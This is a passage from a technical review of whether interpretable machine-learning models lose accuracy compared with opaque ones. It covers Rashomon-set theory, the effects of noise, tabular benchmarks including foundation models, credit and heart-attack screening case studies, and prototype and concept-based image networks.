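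Bruce Hoadley, one of Breiman's readers, had made a similar point at the time. He designed credit scores at Fair Isaac and reported that his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman thought this result was an exception, but Rudin thinks such results are the norm.

### The Rashomon set

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the Rashomon effect into something one can measure. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L̂(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data, and let f̂ be the model in F with the lowest loss. For a chosen margin θ, the Rashomon set is

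R̂(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

If the loss is the error rate, θ is 0.01, and the best model is wrong on 20% of cases, then the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that is wrong on at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the class. For a finite class, it is the fraction of models that are near-optimal.

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), accuracy and interpretability conflict only when none of the accurate models is interpretable, and the size of the trade-off is then the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable one.

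Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose income is below a cut-off, which it can set anywhere from £0 to £100,000. The simple models are the round cut-offs, in multiples of £5,000. On past data, every cut-off from £22,300 to £34,800 has an error within one percentage point of the best. These cut-offs make up the Rashomon set, which is £12,500 wide, so the Rashomon ratio is 12.5%. Any range £5,000 wide contains a round cut-off, so the set must contain at least two. In this case they are £25,000 and £30,000. If only the cut-offs from £26,100 to £27,400 had been good enough, the ratio would have been 1.3% and the set would have contained no round cut-off.

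The existence theorem of Semenova and colleagues extends this reasoning from cut-offs to functions. It concerns a simple class F₁ inside a complex class F₂ and makes two assumptions:

- Every model in the Rashomon set of F₂ has a model from F₁ within a distance δ.
- The loss is bounded, and moving a distance d from one model to another changes it by at most K times d.

The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls of radius δ that fit inside it. With high probability, these simple models also do about as well on new cases as in training, and the bound on the difference depends on the complexity of the simple class rather than that of the complex class.

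Semenova and colleagues also consider a case where the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. Suppose there are 100,000 complex models and 1% are near-optimal. If 526 models are simple, the chance that none of them is near-optimal is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% are near-optimal, the same assurance takes 5,156 simple models. They call this example artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random. Short rule lists all have the same form, and if that form suits a problem badly, they may all fall short of near-optimal accuracy.

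### How much the closeness assumption does

The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that simple models lie close to complex ones. Under this assumption, some simple model lies within δ of the best complex model, so the simple model's loss is at most Kδ higher. If Kδ is no more than θ, this simple model is in the Rashomon set, however small the set is. Closeness alone can therefore guarantee one simple model in the set, and a large Rashomon set guarantees more.

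A close approximation can also require a decision tree with many leaves. A tree gives the same output to every case in a leaf, so it approximates a smooth function by a series of flat steps. A standard result listed by Semenova and colleagues limits the approximation error to a constant times N^(−1/d), where N is the number of steps and d is the number of features. Halving that limit takes 2^d times as many steps, which is 32 times as many with five features and 1,024 with ten. A short tree may still do well if only a few features matter, but an analyst can't determine from the theorem whether that is so.

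Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, consider the assumption reasonable. They argue that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to one deeper tree, and that shallow trees approximate deep ones well when the deep ones aren't deep enough to overfit. The equivalence helps little, because the deeper tree may be far too big to read. The claim about shallow trees is more useful, but whether it holds depends on the data.

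Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to verify. As an indirect test, they suggest running several standard methods and comparing their performance. If the methods perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth searching for an interpretable model. In an example from Rudin and colleagues using credit data, seven types of model had similar accuracy, and a tree with seven leaves matched most of them.

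### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, propose a reason why Rashomon ratios are often large for tabular data. Whether a released prisoner reoffends depends partly on things nobody knows at the time of release, such as whether the person will find a job. One person can therefore reoffend while another with an identical record does not. The paper connects this noise to simple models in four steps.

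Noise first raises the variance of the loss. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes. The model is now wrong on 26% of cases, the 8% where it was wrong and the outcome didn't flip plus the 18% where it was right and the outcome flipped. When a model is wrong with probability e, the variance of its loss is e(1 − e), so the variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. In a test on 400 cases, the standard error of the measured error rate grows from 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points.

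A higher variance makes it harder to tell from the training data how a model will do on new cases. For the models whose error in the whole population is near the minimum, Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the error on new cases exceeds the training error by at most

(2/3n) log(M/η) + √((2σ²/n) log(M/η)),

where n is the number of training cases, M the number of such models and σ² the largest variance of the loss among them. This is only an upper limit, and a higher limit does not prove that the gap itself grows. In their experiments, however, it did. When they added noise to four real datasets, the gap between training and held-out accuracy widened for trees of a fixed depth.

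An analyst who checks models on held-out cases will notice this overfitting and switch to a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues simulated such an analyst with cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn. As they added noise, cross-validation selected shallower trees and boosted models with fewer trees.

A simpler class of models contains a larger share of near-optimal ones. Letting decision trees grow one level deeper creates many more bad trees than good ones. The paper proves this for complete trees on yes-or-no features, assuming that correct cases clearly outnumber incorrect ones in every leaf of a near-optimal tree and that some features are too weak to produce a near-optimal tree by themselves. On 19 datasets, the share of near-optimal models fell as the models became more complex. With so many good models in the simpler class, an analyst may find one that is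 simpler still.

The Rashomon ratio compares models only with the best one in their own class. If all single-question trees are equally inaccurate, the ratio for that class is still 1. A high ratio is therefore encouraging only if held-out tests have already shown that the class contains an accurate model.

In their earlier paper, Semenova and colleagues compared increasingly complex model classes, using deeper trees on 38 classification datasets and higher-degree polynomials on 14 regression datasets. As complexity increased, the training error of the best model first fell while the ratio stayed about level or rose. Then the error levelled off and the ratio fell. This pattern, which they call the Rashomon curve, appeared on all 52 datasets. They suggest choosing the class at the bend, where more complexity stops reducing the error. The curve is good evidence that such a point exists, but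 the tree at the bend may still be too large to read, and a forest or neural network might still be more accurate.

Flipping outcomes also narrows the gap between models more directly. A second model that was wrong on 15% of cases before the noise is wrong on 29% afterwards, so it trails the model in the example by 3 percentage points instead of 5. In general, flipping a share ρ of outcomes at random multiplies the gap between any two models by 1 − 2ρ, so more models fall within a fixed margin of the best. An experiment in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* fits this. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, and the number of near-optimal trees rose on average, although the class of trees stayed the same. They concede that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets is supported more by experiments than by a tight set of theorems.

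An analyst who knows only that data are noisy cannot tell how simple a model can be. *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (Boner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies how much simplification to expect at each noise level for trees and linear models. Boner and colleagues' slides list trees with 4 to 10 leaves that match opaque models on eight recidivism and credit datasets.

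### Problems with little noise

Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems. Whether a photograph contains a chair depends only on the image, so the label has no randomness. When a complicated function determines the labels this way, few other functions may come close to its accuracy, and the Rashomon set can be tiny. The fine detail a complex model picks up is then real, whereas in a noisy problem much of it is chance. Rudin thinks this is why neural networks dominate vision and language but have made little difference to noisy tabular problems. She wrote this before the newest tabular foundation models appeared.

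Breiman's results partly fit this account. The forest beat the single tree by only 1.1 percentage points on diabetes, but by 9 on letters and almost 11 on digits. The glass data fit less well, because the forest was wrong on 22% of cases and still beat the tree by more than 8 points. Much of that error may come from a shortage of data, since there were only 214 samples for six types of glass, so a high error rate alone doesn't show that a problem is noisy.

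Noise also depends on which features the deployer records. The onset of an infection may seem random given only a patient's age and blood pressure, but much less so given hourly laboratory results. If a hospital improves its data, Rudin's expectation of no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability might therefore no longer apply to the same task.

Simple models can sometimes be accurate even when the data contain little noise. Rudin and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method does well because the classes are far apart. But they expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy whenever someone tries to imitate a model that has already been chosen, because that model always gives the same output for the same input and so adds no noise.

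### What changes with more data

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy without defining interpretability. They assume only that somebody has marked some models in a class as interpretable, and that the computer must choose the interpretable model with the lowest training error. They then split the chosen model's error on new cases into two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error that any of the interpretable models could achieve. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing with limited data.

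Restricting the class to interpretable models can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller class allows fewer ways to overfit, but it can never reduce the approximation error, because every model in the smaller class is also in the larger one. Suppose the full class has an approximation error of 8% and an estimation error of 5%, while the interpretable class has 10% and 2%. The interpretable model has the lower total error, 12% compared with 13%. With ten times as much data, if the estimation errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, as in a standard bound, they fall to about 1.6% and 0.6%. The opaque model then has the lower total error, 9.6% compared with 10.6%. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible.

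The noise argument is weaker for large datasets, because the bound above divides the variance by the number of training cases. An analyst can therefore offset twice the variance with about twice the data. A bank with millions of past loans may hardly overfit even though repayment is noisy, and a complex model could then pick up small effects that a short tree misses. More data does not widen the shrunken gaps between models, though, so the bank's gain might still be small.

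Low noise also helps the larger class because, if that class contains a model with almost no error, its estimation error may shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. If the best model in a restricted class still makes many mistakes, that class's estimation error may shrink only at the slower rate.

Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is simplified. It classes each model as interpretable or not, although people may disagree about which models are interpretable, and assumes that this judgement doesn't depend on the training data. It also treats the dataset as fixed, so it leaves out gains from correcting the data, as in Rudin's power grid project.

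### Finding a simple model and understanding it

A simple, accurate model may exist but be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules that join three conditions with "or", where each condition is a list of facts joined by "and", such as "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)". Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can find an accurate rule of this form in every case, even when a perfect one exists.

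The task becomes tractable if the computer is allowed to write the rule in a different form. The same rule can be written as eight conditions that must all hold, such as "A or C or E" and "A or C or F". The computer can find an accurate rule in this form efficiently, but when each list contains many facts, there can be thousands of conditions, too many for people to read.

Such results describe the worst case. Rudin and colleagues report that a modern program found the seven-leaf credit tree in 8.1 seconds, and that another can list every near-optimal sparse tree for many datasets. CART, however, rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many attempts on different samples of the data. An analyst who tries only CART might wrongly conclude that no accurate tree exists.

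A simple model is also not always understandable to its users. The existence theorem uses "simple" in a mathematical sense, which would cover even the small tree that classified digits by single pixels.

The Rashomon effect also limits what readers can learn from a model they understand. In the credit data, scrambling an external estimate of the applicant's risk raised the boosted trees' loss by 18%, but raised an equally accurate additive model's loss by only 1%. Someone who read only the additive model might conclude that the external estimate carries no useful information.

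### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplification can make decisions both less accurate and less fair. They consider an institution that admits the applicants with the highest scores. Each applicant's true value depends on their features but not on their group, and members of a disadvantaged group are less likely to have the features that go with high values. A simple rule uses only some of the features and gives all applicants who match on them the same score, which is their average true value. Short decision trees and rules that drop features altogether both work this way.

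Suppose a college stops reading admissions essays, and 100 applicants have the same grades. Applicants with strong essays have a true value of 90, and those with weak essays have a true value of 50. The advantaged group has 80 applicants, 40 of them with strong essays, and the disadvantaged group has 20, 5 of them with strong essays. Without the essays, the college gives all 100 the average score of 68. It could instead rank the five disadvantaged applicants with strong essays ahead of the other 95. The first students admitted would then be better on average, and more of them would come from the disadvantaged group.

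Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule of this kind can be improved in a similar way. The new rule is at least as good on both average value and the disadvantaged group's share, however many applicants the institution admits, and it is better on both for at least one number of admissions.

Dropping the essays also gives the college a reason to consider group membership. The average value is now 70 in the advantaged group and 60 in the disadvantaged group, so a college that cares only about value would prefer an advantaged applicant to a disadvantaged one with the same grades. If it read the essays, knowing an applicant's group would not improve its estimate of their value. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. After the laws took effect, racial disparities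 in callbacks increased.

Rudin and colleagues reply that this result concerns simplifying a function that someone already has, where they too expect a trade-off, and not learning from noisy outcomes. This is a good reply when data are scarce, because nobody knows the applicants' true values, and a complex rule that estimates them badly could be worse on both counts. But pointing to noise is not enough to answer the argument, because the true value can itself be an average, such as the share of students with certain grades and essays who go on to graduate. An institution with enough data to estimate these averages well would face the problem again.

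The theorem does not establish how large the improvement is, and the better rule may need to use group membership, which the law sometimes forbids. It also does not directly apply to scorecards or GAMs, which add up the effects of features instead of sorting people into groups and averaging. A college worried about this harm could therefore keep an essay score in a GAM instead of using a shorter rule without it, though applicants would then have one more curve to read.

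## Measured accuracy of interpretable and opaque models on tabular data

In theory, accuracy gaps should be small on noisy problems, but the measured gap depends on which interpretable and opaque models researchers compare. Opaque models are usually more accurate than very small interpretable ones. GAMs come much closer to the accuracy of boosted trees, at least on classification tasks. Tabular foundation models have since overtaken boosted trees on the main public benchmarks, so an interpretable model that matches boosted trees may still be less accurate than the best opaque models.

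### Very small models

The INSEAD Knowledge business-school article *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* says a large study found that companies could use a more explainable model without losing accuracy on almost 70% of datasets. In the study itself, the best opaque model scored higher than the best interpretable one on 62 of 90 datasets (68.89%), which is nearly the same percentage but the opposite result.

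The researchers took 90 datasets with two possible outcomes from a public collection, trained models on three quarters of each dataset and tested them on the rest. Their interpretable models were decision trees, logistic regressions and rule sets with at most seven nodes, coefficients or rules. Their opaque models were random forests, small neural networks, support vector machines (which can separate two outcomes with a curved boundary), and versions of the interpretable models with more than 50 such elements. They tuned every model by trying a grid of settings.

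The accuracy gap was small on most datasets and very large on a few, and on a few others the interpretable model was much more accurate. The gap tended to be larger where no straight boundary could separate the outcomes, and smaller where more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome. This roughly fits the argument that noise favours simple models, although irrelevant data is not the same as randomness in the outcomes.

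Seven elements is a severe limit. The researchers tested no GAMs among the interpretable models and no boosted trees among the opaque ones. They measured the accuracy lost by requiring a very small model, which may be greater than the accuracy lost by requiring a GAM, whose curves people can inspect one at a time.

### Additive models and other interpretable methods

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, focused on GAMs. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data, and they reject the view that only opaque models can be highly accurate. This means that a GAM can match an opaque model, though it may not do so on every dataset. They also assessed how readable the GAMs' plots were. Billa and colleagues consider the evidence strong, but narrow because the comparison used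 few datasets and left out other kinds of interpretable model.

Billa and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, but only among interpretable methods, so their results can't show how much less accurate any of these methods is than an opaque one. They used 216 real datasets, 137 for regression (predicting a quantity) and 79 for classification (here, predicting which of two outcomes occurs). They compared nine methods on regression and seven on classification. They tried up to 50 settings per method in each round of tuning and limited decision trees to six levels, since deeper ones would be hard to read.

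In regression, the methods fell into a clear order, with explainable boosting machines (EBMs) first. Three other flexible methods followed: symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data; a GAM whose curves are small neural networks; and a linear model with added squares and products of features. Plain linear models, single decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods came last. EBMs stayed near the top in a harder test, in which Billa and colleagues left a quarter of the range of outcomes out of training and then tested the models on that quarter.

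The methods had no such order in classification. EBMs kept a slight lead and naive Bayes, which treats the features as unrelated, did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much for Billa and colleagues to rank them reliably. They also tried to predict which method would do better from facts about a dataset, such as its size and how much the outcomes overlap. This worked in regression but mostly failed in classification. A bank that wants to predict default therefore has to try several interpretable methods to find the best one. For someone predicting a quantity, such as the cost of a claim, an EBM is a sensible start, and a plain linear formula would be a poor test of how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model.

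Sparse models also took longer to train. Billa and colleagues tested a program that searches for the best possible small decision tree, which took about 100 times as long as the usual heuristics. Its trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate on unseen cases. This gives little support to Rudin's complaint that heuristics produce poor trees, though it does support her point about size. The extra time is rarely a serious obstacle, because each final training run was limited to five minutes on a single processor core.

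### Screening for past heart attacks

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares ten interpretable and opaque models, ranging from logistic regression to two tabular foundation models. The data came from a 2022 national American telephone survey with 442,067 respondents. The task was to identify the 5.68% who reported ever having been diagnosed with a heart attack, using their other answers. The researchers repeated everything on five random splits of the data and did all the tuning on cases outside the test set.

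Published models for this kind of survey often have a reported AUC near 0.89. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suspected target leakage, which occurs when a model uses a feature that is a consequence of the outcome. Two of the 39 features looked like such consequences, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan. People often receive these because they have had a heart attack, so the features are little help in finding people whom doctors have missed. The table shows the AUC of six of the models with all the features, without those two, and with only the 15 features that people can report without having seen a doctor.

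| Model | All 39 features | Without the two leaking features | 15 self-reported features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8223 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8188 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

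Removing the two features lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. That is about eleven times the difference between the best and worst of the ten models that still scored close together, which was only 0.0045. Someone comparing a published opaque model at 0.89 that used the two features with an interpretable one at 0.84 trained without them would wrongly conclude that interpretability lowers AUC substantially.

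Before running the comparison, the researchers decided to count the EBM as non-inferior to another model if the data ruled out, with high confidence, that its AUC was more than 0.005 lower. A difference of 0.005 means that one model wrongly orders five more of every 1,000 pairs made up of one person who has had a heart attack and one who hasn't. The EBM's measured shortfall against TabICL was one pair in 1,000, and the EBM met this criterion against all nine other models on every set of features.

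This is stronger evidence than a finding of "no significant difference", which a small study can produce even when the true gap is large. But the margin is a choice, and the test cannot show that a loss of 0.005 would be harmless in a clinic.

The models also made similar errors once the researchers set a cut-off for calling people in, which was meant to catch at least 85% of past heart attacks. In the test data, the EBM caught 84.8% and XGBoost 84.7%, and both correctly cleared 67.9% of the people without one. Among 10,000 respondents, the EBM would miss about 86 cases and XGBoost about 87, and each would raise about 3,030 false alarms.

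At this cut-off, the EBM detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's, and XGBoost had almost the same gap. The researchers reduced the EBM's gap to about one percentage point by editing its curves and interactions and then adjusting the starting score for each sex. Using separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well and also worked for XGBoost, so reducing the gap did not require an interpretable model. However, the EBM made the cause easier to find, because its plots showed that sex affected the score through its interactions with age, general health and smoking.

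The AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, so it doesn't measure whether the estimated risks are accurate. The EBM and the other conventional models initially misestimated risk by more than 20 percentage points on average. The researchers had given the rare heart attack cases extra weight in training, and when they retrained the EBM without it, the average error fell to 0.3 points. A clinician who read a risk off the first EBM would have understood how the model added it up but got a badly wrong number.

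The models differed far more in speed than in accuracy. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. When the researchers applied the 2022 models unchanged to the 2023 survey, the models' AUCs changed by no more than 0.002.

The result is convincing for this survey but may not carry over to other medical tasks. The outcome was a past heart attack that the respondent had survived and knew about, which is easier to study than a future one. The survey answers are also less detailed than hospital records. The two foundation models date from 2025, and TabPFN v2 received samples of only 10,000 respondents at a time. A newer model might do better, but TabICL had more than 265,000 respondents to learn from, and its AUC was only 0.001 higher than the EBM's. The most likely reason such different methods reached almost the same AUC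 is that the answers contain little more information to extract.

### Tabular foundation models on public benchmarks

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *TabArena*, a public leaderboard by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025). They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. They consulted the methods' developers where they could, to give each method a fair chance. For most methods, they tested the default settings and 200 random ones, and also averaged the predictions from several settings in an ensemble.

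TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. A method 400 points ahead of another should beat it in about 10 of 11 comparisons. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. When Erickson and colleagues launched the leaderboard in 2025, boosted trees were still strong contenders and foundation models did best on small datasets.

By October 2026, foundation models held the first 19 places. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full leaderboard of 99 entries, which allows a direct comparison between an EBM and the newest foundation models. The table below shows some of the entries. For conventional methods, it gives the tuned ensemble, except for the random forest, which sets the scale.

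| Method | Elo, all 51 datasets | Improvability, all | Elo, 13 regression datasets | Improvability, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 2,395 | 0.7% |
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 1,626 | 11.7% | 1,807 | 4.9% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 16.7% | 1,521 | 10.2% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 1,150 | 16.4% |
| Random forest, default | 1,000 | 28.0% | 1,000 | 17.8% |
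| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 435 | 38.7% |

These ratings imply that CatBoost would beat the EBM in about 70% of comparisons, and that Kumo-Tabular would beat it in about 98%. On this benchmark, the EBM is slightly behind boosted trees and well behind the best foundation model.

Elo, however, counts wins regardless of margin, so the improvability columns give a better idea of how far apart the methods are. Prior Labs defines improvability as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the error of the method in question, averaged over the datasets. The practical meaning of the EBM's 20.6% depends on how large its error was. If the EBM has an AUC of 0.80 on a dataset, its error is 0.20, and a 20% reduction would raise the AUC to 0.84. If its AUC is already 0.995, the same reduction would raise it to 0.996. The best method also varies from dataset to dataset,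 and nobody knows in advance which it will be.

The leaderboard also shows the difference between classification and regression. Overall improvability is an average over 38 classification and 13 regression datasets, so subtracting the regression part gives the classification figures, which are about 22% for the EBM and 19% for CatBoost. The EBM trails boosted trees by about 3 percentage points in classification and 6 in regression. The claim that GAMs match boosted trees looks close to right for classification but too optimistic for regression.

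If anything, these figures overstate the accuracy of a readable EBM. TabArena normally trains eight copies of a model on different parts of the data and averages them. The tuned ensemble, which is rated 1,254, also averages across several settings. A lender that wanted one set of curves to print and check might get a lower score. Even with eight copies, the EBM with default settings is rated 1,192.

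Cheng and colleagues also report results on a second benchmark, BeyondArena, which has 142 datasets, including 27 with more than 100,000 rows. Some of the datasets test models on later periods or on groups absent from training. Kumo-Tabular leads there too, but by less. Its ratings imply that it would beat the tuned CatBoost ensemble in about 80% of classification comparisons and 86% of regression ones, compared with 96% overall on TabArena. None of the 41 entries is an EBM, so the size of the EBM's disadvantage on these datasets is unknown.

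Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested eight foundation models on 171 classification datasets and found that many of their layers added little accuracy. When they replaced half of each network's main layers with a single linear step, the median loss was at most 0.002 AUC. One of the networks, TabFM, still beat tuned boosted trees after the replacement. Some models lost little even when only one layer block remained. Averaged across six of the models, the loss from cutting to one block was largest on a dataset whose labels follow an exact logical rule. This is only one dataset, but the result fits the expectation that extra complexity helps most where there is no noise.

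This suggests that foundation models' advantage over boosted trees comes less from depth than one might think, so smaller models might be able to capture more of it. It doesn't make foundation models themselves interpretable.

The ranking changes quickly. *Seldon TFM family* (November 2026) reports that the TabArena leaderboard had grown to 109 entries, with a new version of the LimiX foundation model in first place. A deployer who chose an interpretable model in 2024 because it matched boosted trees would have good reason to repeat the comparison.

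The leaderboards and the heart attack survey are compatible because the leaderboards average over many kinds of problem, and a foundation model can improve accuracy a great deal on some and almost not at all on others. For a bank or hospital, that average matters less than the accuracy gap between models on its own data. It can measure this gap with little effort because a foundation model needs no training on the new table.

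### The FICO credit data

The credit data behind the seven-leaf tree come from a 2018 competition held by FICO, where Hoadley had designed scorecards. The competition asked for post-hoc explanations because the organisers thought no model could be both interpretable and accurate on these data. The task is to predict default from 23 features of people's credit histories. The borrowers seem to be an unusually risky group in which defaults are about as common as repayments, so a model that always gives the same answer would be right about half the time.

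Rudin and colleagues list the accuracy of several methods, mostly averaged over ten test sets. The last column shows each accuracy as the number of wrong predictions per 10,000.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Wrong per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 | 3,030 |
| Decision tree with seven leaves | about 72% | not given | about 2,800 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 | 2,780 |
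| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 | 2,770 |
| Sparse GAM | 72.4% | 0.791 | 2,760 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% | 0.799 | 2,730 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 | 2,690 |
| Additive risk model with two layers | 73.8% | 0.806 | 2,620 |

The additive risk model, which Rudin and colleagues class as interpretable, has the highest accuracy. The sparse GAM matches the boosted trees' accuracy using only 11 of the 23 features and no interactions, and it took a computer about three seconds to find.

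The organisers were clearly wrong about this dataset. But Rudin and colleagues didn't test any tabular foundation models, and all the methods in the table predate the newest ones. The opaque methods they tested reached similar accuracy despite being very different from one another, so a foundation model seems unlikely to be much more accurate, though only a test on the same data could settle it.

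### Turning a small gap into extra errors

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a year from borrowers like these and wants the seven-leaf tree because its staff can apply it by hand. The tree is right 72% of the time, and the support vector machine, the most accurate opaque model in the table, is right 72.7% of the time. The tree would therefore make 0.007 × 10,000 = 70 more errors a year.

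The difference of 70 errors may be due to chance. The support vector machine's accuracy varied by about 2.3 percentage points from one test set to another. With ten test sets, the standard error of its average is roughly 2.3/√10, or 0.7 points, which is as large as the gap between the models. Their ranking might well reverse on another sample. The lender could get a better comparison by running both models on the same applications and counting those that only one model gets wrong.

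If the gap is real, its consequences depend on which errors the tree adds. Accuracy doesn't show this because it counts every error equally. Suppose the lender loses £5,000 when it accepts someone who defaults and £500 in profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Seventy extra defaults would cost the lender £350,000 a year, or £35 per application. Seventy extra refusals would cost it only £35,000, but 70 people would go without a loan they could have repaid.

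The lender can also work out how many errors people would have to correct by reading the tree for it to match the support vector machine's accuracy. The tree makes 2,800 errors, so they would have to correct 70, or one in 40, without adding any new ones. Clerks might correct that many by spotting wrongly recorded missed payments, but they might easily add more than that if they overrule the tree on a hunch.

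The additive risk model is a better option for the lender in this case, with 180 fewer errors than the tree and 110 fewer than the support vector machine. The lender loses accuracy only if it requires a model small enough to apply by hand. Choosing among interpretable models matters more here than choosing between interpretable and opaque ones.

The same gap of 0.7 percentage points would be much more serious in a problem with little noise. If an opaque model were wrong on 0.5% of cases and an interpretable one on 1.2%, the errors per 10,000 cases would more than double, from 50 to 120, whereas 70 extra errors add only 2.6% to the lender's total. The number of decisions matters too. A clinic with 200 patients a year would see one or two extra errors, while a payment company would see 700,000 in 100 million transactions.

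## Interpretable options for images and language

The comparisons so far have used tables whose columns mean something on their own. The pixels of a photograph don't, so Rudin and colleagues argue that "interpretable" has to mean something different for images. Using few features makes a scorecard easier to read, but a model that classified photographs from five pixels would make no sense. For images, they recommend neural networks whose intermediate steps people can inspect. A hospital that wants a computer to classify x-rays therefore can't expect a model that its doctors can follow from start to finish, but it can choose a network in which they can follow some of the steps.

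### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, describe ProtoPNet, the first detailed design of this kind. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network, usually one that somebody has already trained on other pictures, turns the photograph into a coarse grid. Each cell of the grid is a list of numbers that summarises one region.
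2. ProtoPNet measures the distance from every cell to every prototype, which is also a list of numbers.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the closest cell and converts the distance into a similarity score.
4. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each class. The class with the highest total wins.

During training, ProtoPNet must make each prototype identical to the list of numbers for some region of a training image, so a user can look at that region, as *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes. Suppose a photograph of a bird scores 4 for similarity to a cardinal's crest and 3 for similarity to a cardinal's wing, with weights of 1.2 and 0.8. These two prototypes add 4.8 + 2.4 = 7.2 points to the total for "cardinal", and the user can check whether the two stored pictures resemble the new bird.

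Researchers disagree about whether interpretable networks for images are less accurate than opaque ones. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they lose no accuracy, even on the most challenging benchmarks. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), opaque models typically do better on images, and building truly interpretable models that match them is still an unsolved problem.

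Whether prototypes reduce accuracy seems to depend on the comparison. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) tested a new prototype network on five sets of similar-looking categories, such as bird species and car models. They report that it consistently outperformed the same underlying networks without prototypes, across several designs and sizes. So adding prototypes to a given network need not reduce its accuracy. But a deployer who doesn't need prototypes can choose any image model, including a larger one, and these tests don't show how the prototype network would compare with that model.

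Accuracy also varies between designs. Davoodi and colleagues trained six prototype networks built on the same type of underlying network, aiming for at least 70% accuracy in distinguishing 196 car models. One of them, ProtoPool, reached only 49.53%.

Prototypes can also fail as explanations. *Diverse by Design* (Lin, 2026), for instance, reports that they tend to converge on the same features. If all ten prototypes for a cardinal show its red crest, ten matches give the user only one piece of evidence. Lin's remedy, which forces each prototype to specialise, reached 81.69% accuracy on a standard set of 200 bird species.

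OPAL addresses duplication by reserving a few slots for each class and making all the slots compete for every region, so a region that counts strongly for one slot counts less for the others. But its slots are fixed in advance and are not copies of training patches. A user sees which regions of the new photograph counted, but has to work out what each slot stands for.

A more basic problem is that the network's measure of similarity may not match a person's. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these models, shows a bird that one network rated 0.960 to 0.993 similar to prototypes that people may find quite unlike it. The survey describes this problem as unresolved. Davoodi and colleagues found that some prototypes pointed to irrelevant background. They also found that the rectangles ProtoPNet draws around prototypes can include part of the bird even when the network is responding only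 to the background, so a user could wrongly believe the explanation makes sense.

Two matched patches may both show a red crest, while their numbers agree mainly because of the lighting. Because the match alone doesn't reveal this, *This Looks Like That, Because ...* applies a further explanation method to ProtoPNet's prototypes. The addition in step four is readable, but the first step, which determines what counts as similar, is as opaque as in any other network. A radiologist can usefully reject a match that looks wrong, but can't find out why the network made it.

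### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model bases its predictions on concepts described in words, rather than on pictures as a prototype network does. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as two functions applied in sequence. An encoder g turns the image x into predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x), and a second function f turns those concepts into the label, ŷ = f(ĉ). The second function can be as simple as a weighted sum.

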